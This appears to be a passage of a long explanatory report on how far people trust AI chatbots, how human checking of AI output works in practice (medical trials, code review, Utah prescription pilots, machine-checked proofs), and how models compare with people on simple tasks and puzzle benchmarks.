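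Familiarity may build confidence in AI, as NORC suggests, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it, and a single poll can't separate the two effects. Six in ten Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and fewer cited worries about privacy or accuracy, so distrust isn't the main reason people stay away.

People can reasonably use a source they distrust if they check it, but few seem to do so. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 44% of people who use AI for news trust it, while only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. If trust means acting on an answer without checking it, many people trust chatbots more than they say they do in surveys.

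Some people may not check AI-generated information because they find it hard to do. Only 20% of Americans told AP-NORC that it is easy to verify whether such information is accurate. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports from Pew's August survey that 57% of people who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate. That figure isn't an error rate, because readers miss some errors and doubt some true statements. Only 29% of these readers find it easy to tell what is true.

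### Differences between countries

Britons are unusually distrustful of AI chatbots. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* cites the *Digital News Report*, in which a fifth of people worldwide trusted chatbots' answers but only 6% of people in the UK did. Use of chatbots for news was also lowest in the UK, at 4%, compared with 6% in the United States, 12% in Greece and 14% in South Korea. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that more people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it in most of the six countries it covered, but not in the UK.

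Answer quality probably doesn't explain this, since models learn from far more text in English than in Greek or Korean. The *Digital News Report* suggests that low trust may partly explain low use. It also links the use of chatbots for news to how much people already rely on online platforms for news.

Use of generative AI is growing even where enthusiasm is limited. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including the UK and Japan. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. The earlier report covered only six countries, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

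### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries trusted the right answers, which polls can't show. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, the doctor saw the answer and citations from CORA, a retrieval system running on the open model Llama 4 Scout. The doctor judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

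The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they sometimes trusted CORA too little and sometimes too much. They rejected CORA's answer in 36% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong (61 of 171), and gave up their own right answer in 35% of the cases where CORA was wrong (17 of 48).

Although the two rates are almost equal, the doctors lost far more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher if they had always accepted its answer. If they had always picked the right answer when either they or CORA had it, they would have scored 94%. These were exam-style questions, and the score treats all errors as equally serious, so the results don't establish that doctors should defer to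 such a system when treating patients.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (February 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which people used a chatbot to answer quiz questions, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted plausible falsehoods in the chatbot's replies, and participants had a search engine open beside it. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), those of the 77 participants who adopted more of the falsehoods often pasted in whole paragraphs without first understanding the task. Some hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it anyway.

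### What makes an answer convincing

The best-known study of how well people judge a model's answers is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Its 301 participants read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which the participants couldn't see.

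People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of this *calibration gap* may differ in everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of these questions right, so someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would naturally guess too high.

The *discrimination gap* is more worrying. It is the difference between how well the models' confidence and people's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. On the AUROC scale, where guessing gives 0.5, the models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the standard explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

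The wording and length of an explanation affected people's confidence in an answer much more than their ability to judge whether it was right. Participants trusted an answer most when it began "I am sure", less when it began "I am somewhat sure", and least when it began "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of confidence.

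On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of these matched the model's. When participants chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. So accepting the model's answer was reasonable for people who knew little about the subject, even though the model was often wrong.

Other experiments suggest that people mistake fluency for reliability. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes one in which people searching with a language model tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where its accuracy was low. In another, participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable", although false answers can sound as reasonable as true ones.

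Citations can be even more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, some doctors started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that none of CORA's sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases (35%) when they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the experiment didn't assign supportive citations at random. A doctor whom CORA had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously. Even so, the 57-percentage-point difference is too large to dismiss, and the doctors were specialists who had been told to judge the sources separately from the answer.

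### Why trust goes too far in both directions

Seeing a single error can reasonably lower a user's trust a lot. Suppose a user thinks a model is equally likely to be a good one that errs on 2% of questions or a poor one that errs on 20%. An error is ten times as likely from the poor model, so after seeing one the user should be about 91% sure that the model is poor. A right answer is only $0.98/0.80 \approx 1.2$ times as likely from the good model, so the user would then need to see about 11 right answers to return to even odds.

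People lose too much trust in a model when they judge it by an error that has little to do with the task at hand. A person who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may stop using it to translate mail from a landlord, although the two tasks have little in common. People also notice errors they would never make themselves, and take them as signs of general stupidity. Psychologists call this excessive loss of trust after a machine errs *algorithm aversion*.

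A long run of answers that seem right misleads people, because they miss many errors. If a model errs on 5% of questions, the chance of no errors in 50 answers is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. But a user who catches only one error in five notices errors in only 1% of answers, so the chance of noticing none in 50 is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. The user may then trust the model just as much on harder questions, where it errs more often.

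### How a better model can let more errors through

If people check less as a model improves, more errors can get past them. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are wrong and $c$ the share that a user checks, chosen at random. If a check always finds the error, the share of answers with an uncaught error is

$$p(1-c).$$

Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and its user checks 90% of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and 10 of those go uncaught. A new model is wrong only 4% of the time, so the user relaxes and checks half of the answers. Now 40 are wrong and 20 go uncaught. The error rate fell by a factor of 2.5, but the share of unchecked answers rose by a factor of 5, so the number of uncaught errors doubled.

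The user may still be better off. If each check takes one minute and each uncaught error wastes 20 minutes, the user spends $900 + 10\times 20 = 1{,}100$ minutes with the old model and $500 + 20\times 20 = 900$ with the new one. The user loses time by switching only if each uncaught error wastes more than 40 minutes. Checking less is probably sensible for someone drafting emails but could be disastrous for someone filing court documents. The danger is greater when the person who saves time by not checking isn't the one who suffers from the error.

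### Do the remedies work?

An obvious remedy is for the model's wording to express doubt when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only the ratings where the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence. In those ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for the second improvement was strong for two of the models and moderate for PaLM 2. People were still generally less well calibrated than the models. This was a simulation based on existing ratings, so it doesn't show how people would respond to such a chatbot over months of use.

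Verbal hedges such as "I'm not sure but..." reduced overreliance in experiments summarised in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). But hedges can only be as reliable as the confidence estimates they are based on. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found cases where a model gave close to zero confidence to a wrong answer presented as the user's, but up to 60% when the same answer was presented as its own.

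A standing warning that a chatbot can make mistakes is much less informative, because it appears beside both right and wrong answers. It may make people more cautious in general, but it can't help them choose which answers to check. If it only makes them reject more answers overall, they will reject more right ones too, and the dermatologists were already losing more by rejecting right answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

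Links to sources can reduce overreliance, according to the same review of experiments, although few people open them. In the dermatology study, the doctors' judgement of the citations helped predict whether CORA was right. CORA was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors who rated the citations saw support in at least one source, and on 66% of the others. When a right answer from CORA could correct a doctor's mistake, the doctors adopted it in 77% of cases if they saw support and in 34% if they didn't.

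The doctors gave too much weight to the lack of a supporting source. In the unsupported cases where only CORA or only the doctor was right, CORA was right in 50 and the doctor in 25, so doctors with no other evidence would have done better to accept CORA's answer. Citations made doctors 43 percentage points more likely to accept right answers and 57 points less likely to resist wrong ones, so a developer who adds citations also needs to make sure that the sources support the claims.

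Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the model's answer, a technique called *cognitive forcing*. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, review experiments in which this reduced overreliance, but it doesn't always prevent it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, and they still abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one.

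The same review finds that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check, but not when they merely look authoritative. A reader given a link to a 60-page guideline still has to find the relevant passage. Quoting the relevant sentence and linking to its page lets the reader compare the claim with the source in seconds.

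## How does unreliability limit what models are used for?

The time it takes to check an answer often matters more than how often the model is wrong. A model that gets a tenth of its answers wrong can save a lot of work if each check takes seconds, while a model that gets only a hundredth wrong can save none if checking takes as long as doing the task.

### When using a model pays

Suppose a person needs $h$ minutes for a task and makes a serious error with probability $p_h$, and an error that nobody catches wastes $L$ minutes. A model makes a serious error with probability $p$. Instructing it takes $a$ minutes, checking its work takes $k$, and the check misses a share $m$ of the errors. Leaving aside the time for repairs, using the model pays when

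$$a+k+p\,m\,L \;<\; h+p_h L.$$

If nobody checks, $k=0$ and $m=1$.

In two invented tasks, a person errs 2% of the time. The first is to write a spreadsheet formula, which the person can test on a few rows ($h=20$, $a=1$, $k=2$, $p=10\%$, $m=5\%$, $L=60$). The second is to report which of a company's contracts restrict a change of ownership ($h=300$, $a=5$, $k=280$, $p=5\%$, $m=20\%$, $L=10{,}000$). Checking the second answer takes almost as long as doing the task, because the only way to find an omitted clause is to read the contracts.

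| Expected cost in minutes | Spreadsheet formula | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 21.2 | 500 |
| Model, unchecked | 7 | 505 |
| Model, checked | 3.3 | 385 |

The model's reliability hardly matters for the formula. If the model were wrong in half of cases, the time needed, including checking, would rise only to 4.5 minutes, plus the time to fix errors.

For the contracts, using the model and having a person check its output has the lowest expected cost, but it cuts working time only from 300 minutes to 285, so it would do little for a law firm that wants to reduce its lawyers' hours. Nearly all the benefit comes from having two readers instead of one. Skipping the check saves the hours but costs slightly more overall than using a person, because of the expected loss from errors.

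If $p$ falls below 3.5%, the check takes more time than it saves, and skipping it cuts the working time from 285 minutes to 5. A fairly small improvement in reliability can therefore have a large effect on who does the work. But the firm has to know that $p$ has fallen, and distinguishing an error rate of 3% from one of 5% takes several hundred checked examples.

### Errors over many steps

An agent working through a long task can go wrong at any step. If each step is right with probability $s$, independently of the others, then all $n$ steps are right with probability $s^n$.

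| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Checking each step makes an agent much more likely to finish a long task without an error. Suppose the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a check catches 90% of its errors and never rejects correct work. If the agent repeats any step that fails the check, only about 0.1% of accepted steps are wrong, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 90%. The agent has to repeat only about one step in the whole task.

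Checking only at the end is much less efficient. Even with a perfect check, an agent that started over after each failure would need 273 steps on average, compared with 101 if it checked after every step.

Real errors aren't independent. A false statement can mislead the agent at later steps, much as incorrect references carried over between rounds in HalluHard. A checker that is another copy of the same model may make the same mistake. But many errors are harmless or easy to detect. When a program crashes, the agent learns of the error without a separate check, which isn't true of a wrong date in a memo.

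### Does a human check work?

The usual safeguard is to let a person make the final decision. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

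Whether combining people with AI helped depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified photographs of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same set-up, people detected fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 69%.

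Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. There is a simpler reason too. Let $A$ be the number of cases where only the AI is right and $B$ the number where only the person is. If the person wrongly overrules the AI in a share $x$ of the first group and rightly overrules it in a share $y$ of the second, the combination beats the AI only if

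$$yB > xA.$$

When the AI is much better, $A$ is much larger than $B$, so even a person with fairly good judgement loses more than they gain.

Most of these AI systems predate current chatbots, and about 85% of the results concern choices between fixed options. But the dermatologists who used a language model in the 2026 trial fit the same pattern. They did better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone.

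Combinations of people and AI did significantly better at creating something, such as a text or an image, than at making decisions. Their average gain on creation tasks over the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.19, which is not clearly different from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Deciding in advance which parts of a task go to the person and which to the AI might work better, but only three of the experiments tested this, too few to tell whether it helps. All these averages also measure performance on the whole task, whereas an employer may want a person mainly to catch rare but disastrous errors.

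### Code review under pressure

Programmers have long reviewed each other's proposed changes, called pull requests, before adding them to a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

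Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
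| Review included a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |

The total number of pull requests also tripled, so roughly nine times as many as before had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

The obvious signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This could mean that the automated reviewers were good enough, or that much human review had never caught serious errors. The damage may also take longer to show. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss undetected defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Whichever is right, reviewers relaxed because they had more code than they could read, not because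 anyone had shown that the AI was reliable enough.

Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors cause it. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially strong signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

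Automated code review also gives people more to check. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. But AI can also help people check faster, and 79% used it to understand a change or guide their review. A quarter used it to decide which changes deserved their attention, which is reasonable when reviewers are scarce, as long as the AI doesn't overlook dangerous changes.

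### Loosening the check in stages

A regulator can require a full check at first and relax it as evidence builds up, as Utah is trying with prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

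In the first pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions for common long-term conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review a sample of 5–10% each month. In a second pilot, Nolla Health's AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which prescriptions for 100 patients need advance approval, those in a stage covering 500 are reviewed daily after they are issued, and a sample is then reviewed weekly.

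Both pilots also limit the harm an error can do. Doctronic's system can't renew controlled substances or change a treatment, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician. Nolla's can choose only among approved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. In the cost model, these rules lower $L$, which makes a given error rate easier to accept. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI (Fortune, 2026), so an insurer has priced part of the expected loss.

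The early results are reasonably good. Over the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Human Progress reports 97%, but this counts a recommendation as acceptable if at least one of two physicians agreed. The reviewers thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to a physician. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and the disagreements generally involved mild risks.

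The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it, though the state has started an independent evaluation. The company's better-known figure of 99.2% agreement comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, a different task.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase but doesn't address the later ones. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), Public Citizen objects that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

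The early phases are good at finding common errors but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If they found none in 1,250, it could still be as high as 0.24%. Suppose the system then handled 1,000 renewals a month, physicians reviewed 10% of them, and one renewal in 2,000 contained a dangerous error. Reviewers would see such an error about once every 20 months, which is longer than the 12-month pilot.

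Pharmacists and patients can also ask for a physician's review, and Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of. These reports may well reveal more dangerous errors than the sample does. In its proposal, Doctronic also promises to keep improving the system using clinical outcomes. That is sensible, but the system patients use in the third phase may differ from the one that passed the first, which would make the earlier results weaker evidence about it.

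### Proof instead of trust

A machine can check some work almost perfectly. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is a series of formal steps, and a small program tests whether each follows from the rules. If the program accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or a model that invents things wrote it. The model can fail many times, because each failed attempt uses only computing time.

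Software developers can use the same method to prove that a program has a certain property, but this used to take an enormous amount of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core whose verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after first fixing bugs in some of them. These properties are much narrower than full correctness. One result, for instance, rules out memory errors in single-threaded test programs built from a particular library, for inputs up to a set size.

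Machine checking also keeps errors from building up over long chains of reasoning. When Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the final result depended on 29,511 smaller theorems, according to Anthropic. If each had an independent 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only about 5%, but the proof assistant checked every one.

But checking the steps doesn't ensure progress. In early attempts, Claude's agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to a platform with a shared map of theorem statements, which showed the agents what to prove next.

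People still have to check that the theorem matches what they meant. A model asked to prove that a program sorts a list might prove only that the output is in order, which a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy. A proof can also rely on an extra assumption that somebody slipped in. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers to Lean against trusting an AI-written proof just because it compiles, and recommends keeping the theorem statements in separate files and using tools that compare the proofs against them. A person then has to read the statements, which are usually far shorter than the proofs.

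This works only when people can state exactly what they want. Nobody can write a formal definition of a good legal memo or a wise diagnosis, so most professional work still needs the expensive kind of check.

### Is distrust what holds adoption back?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. But in McKinsey's survey for *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

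The high share among computing firms is what one would expect if the effort of checking limits adoption, since running a program quickly reveals many of its errors. But these firms also do work that is already digital and have staff who know the technology, which could explain their adoption rate instead. Among individuals, lack of interest is a more common reason for not using chatbots than worries about accuracy.

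Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan offer a different explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change.

He and colleagues' results support them. The company they studied was about as favourable a place for AI as one could find, with no limits on spending and strong encouragement from its leaders, yet it took ten months to approach its target. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI, and most of the further gain came as the developer used it more. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in newer collections of code. In older ones the estimated rise was only 12%, which could be due to chance.

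He and colleagues found no extra gain in output for AI users, compared with non-users, after any of three major model releases. If errors were the main obstacle, better models might have produced such a gain, so the result is evidence that they are not. The evidence is weak, because few developers were still working without AI by then, and the comparison misses any benefit that reached everybody at once.

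The two explanations overlap. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones, partly because open-ended work is harder to check. Much of the organisational change that firms need also involves handling errors, such as deciding which code a person must read. In Utah, the immediate obstacle to AI prescriptions was the law, but the law requires a licensed prescriber largely because prescribing errors can hurt people.

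So distrust probably stops few people from trying AI. Unreliability matters more when a firm wants to remove the person who checks the output. For work like the contract review above, a more accurate model would save few hours until someone measured its error rate on the firm's own contracts and the firm's clients and insurer accepted that rate.

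## Which simple tasks do people still do more reliably?

People are probably still more reliable than AI at some simple visual tasks, such as counting partly hidden objects in a picture. Their advantage is smaller than widely shared examples of absurd AI mistakes suggest, because people get easy questions wrong too.

### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people should find easy. The questions were new, but inspired by elementary AI errors that had spread on social media. Each had to be simple and need no expertise, and a wrong answer had to look ridiculous. At least one of five models available in mid-2026 also had to fail the question at least once in four attempts.

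They then wrote variants that changed the names, the order or the picture but tested the same skill. The final test has 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The prompts include images in 79 of the families. The models had no tools, so they couldn't run code or search the web.

Each model answered every prompt six times. If $c_j$ of the six answers to prompt $j$ are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is $\binom{c_j}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$. The score for a family multiplies these chances for its four prompts:

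$$\text{family score}=\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

Each prompt contributes a factor of 1 to its family's score if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. If just one of a family's 24 answers is wrong, its score falls from 1 to 1/3. The average score over all families estimates how often a model would get 16 answers in a row right, four on each of a family's four prompts.

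The five models with the best family scores were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable when one error makes a whole set of 16 answers count as wrong. The table compares the measured scores with two predictions calculated from the published results.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Predicted family score, all attempts independent | Predicted family score, only the four prompts independent | Measured family score |
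|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 14% | 25.6% |

If all 16 attempts were independent, the family score would be the single-attempt accuracy to the power of 16. The actual score is much higher, because a model that fails a prompt once tends to fail it again. A second prediction assumes only that the four prompts are independent of each other, and raises the measured chance of getting one prompt right four times to the power of four. This is nearly correct for the best models, so failing one prompt is only weak evidence that a model will fail the others in the family. The cause is usually something about one particular picture or wording.

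GPT-6.2 Astra makes almost all of its errors on the same few prompts. It answered 97.9% of the 544 prompts correctly at least once in four attempts and 97.5% correctly all four times, so it fails roughly 11 prompts nearly every time. Asking it again would hardly help, and checking whether its answers agree would miss most of these errors. GPT-6 Luna is far less consistent. In four attempts, it would give both right and wrong answers on about a quarter of the prompts, so repeating the question would expose many more of its mistakes.

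Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability rarely explains why leading models fail these tasks, since the models solve nearly every family at least once in 16 attempts. Their conclusion is too generous because, by this measure, a model gets full marks for a family if it answers one prompt correctly in three of six attempts, even if it always fails the other three prompts. A model that never reads a particular picture correctly does seem to lack an ability, although a narrow one.

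### How well did people do?

Kelly and colleagues tested people only on the original questions. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions once, with pen and paper but no calculator or web search, and were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others with ambiguous wording or faulty variants. On the 136 original questions that remained, people were right 90.8% of the time, usually taking about a minute.

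Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on single attempts. The models' figures also cover the variants, but the leading models scored about as well on these as on the originals. So the best models are more accurate on this collection of "easy" questions as a whole than the people who took the test.

The comparison isn't exact. The filter probably makes the human figure too high, because a question that each person had only a 70% chance of solving would pass it about 65% of the time. Choosing questions that earlier models had failed lowers the models' scores. Kelly and colleagues also don't describe how they recruited the people, except that they excluded anyone who had written or reviewed the question, and a different group might have been more careful.

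Many of the human errors were slips. For example, three of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. Other errors look a lot like hallucinations. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

Nobody gave people the variants or asked them the same question several times, so there are no human results to compare with the family scores. If people's errors were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since some questions are harder than others and some people are more careful. But there is no evidence that a typical person would beat GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%.

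People and models struggle with different things. On the 315 candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%). On the original questions in the final test, the 18 models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and rule-following. The two sets of questions differ, so only the order of the categories can be compared. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest skills for people and among the hardest for models.

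On vision questions that all four people had solved, the models averaged 81%. This is the test's best evidence of a human advantage, but the average includes small, cheap models, and the people score 100% only because questions that any of them missed were left out. Against the strongest models, people probably have an advantage on only a few awkward pictures.

### Why more reasoning helps less with pictures

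One sample prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. A model has to find each mug, decide which ones are in the foreground, look for steam above each and count the mugs without any. A chain of written reasoning handles only the counting well. If the model mistakes two overlapping mugs for one, it can count carefully and still answer three.

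Another picture shows a neon sign with letters in several colours, and the task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word. The right answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue. Reasoning can help a model spell out each word and find its third letter, a step people might rush. But the model still has to match that letter to the right spot in the picture and identify its colour.

A likely explanation is that a model's written reasoning starts from an internal representation of the image. If that representation has lost or blurred a detail, longer reasoning may just repeat the misreading. *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't test this mechanism directly, but its comparison of effort settings is consistent with it.

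| Skill | Average gain in family score from low to highest effort, 18 models |
|---|---|
| Following strict constraints | 28.5 points |
| Reordering or editing text | 26.0 points |
| Identifying colours | 4.9 points |
| Counting objects | 1.9 points |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. More effort raised GPT-6.2 Astra's family score on vision from 83.7% to 90.2%, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen's fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. These scores have wide margins of error because there were only 51 vision families, so even Gemini's drop could be partly due to chance.

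Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception, including 31% to misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% to miscounting. Some of the errors were Claude's own, but Gemini 4 Carbon attributed almost the same share, 72%, to visual perception. These shares are less striking given that 58% of the prompts contain images.

Models from different companies often fail on the same picture. In one family of four prompts about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three prompts together produced 11 failures. The researchers checked that the prompt had a clear answer, but they didn't test it on people, who might also have found it unusually hard.

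### Unfamiliar games

Until recently, people held a much larger lead at working out unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced 135 small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they must discover what the controls do and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so knowledge learned from text is of limited use. At launch in March 2026, the best of the four leading models tested scored 0.5%.

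The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the model takes $a$, with $a \ge h$, the model earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

Taking twice as many moves as the baseline therefore earns only 25%. The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count more.

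This test has a much better human baseline than most. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study with 458 participants. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, wrote on the forum Hacker News that participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Many were unemployed or underemployed.

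The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people finished each game. According to Chollet, between two and eight did, and usually at least five. The average completion rate therefore can't be above 80%, and an ordinary tester would probably score well below 100%.

By September 2026, people had largely lost their lead. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives newer scores from the results the foundation released on 4 December.

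| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting GPT-5.6 also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories so that they still fit in its context window. The standard set-up is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but preserving the reasoning seems fairer for a comparison with people, who remember why they made their last move.

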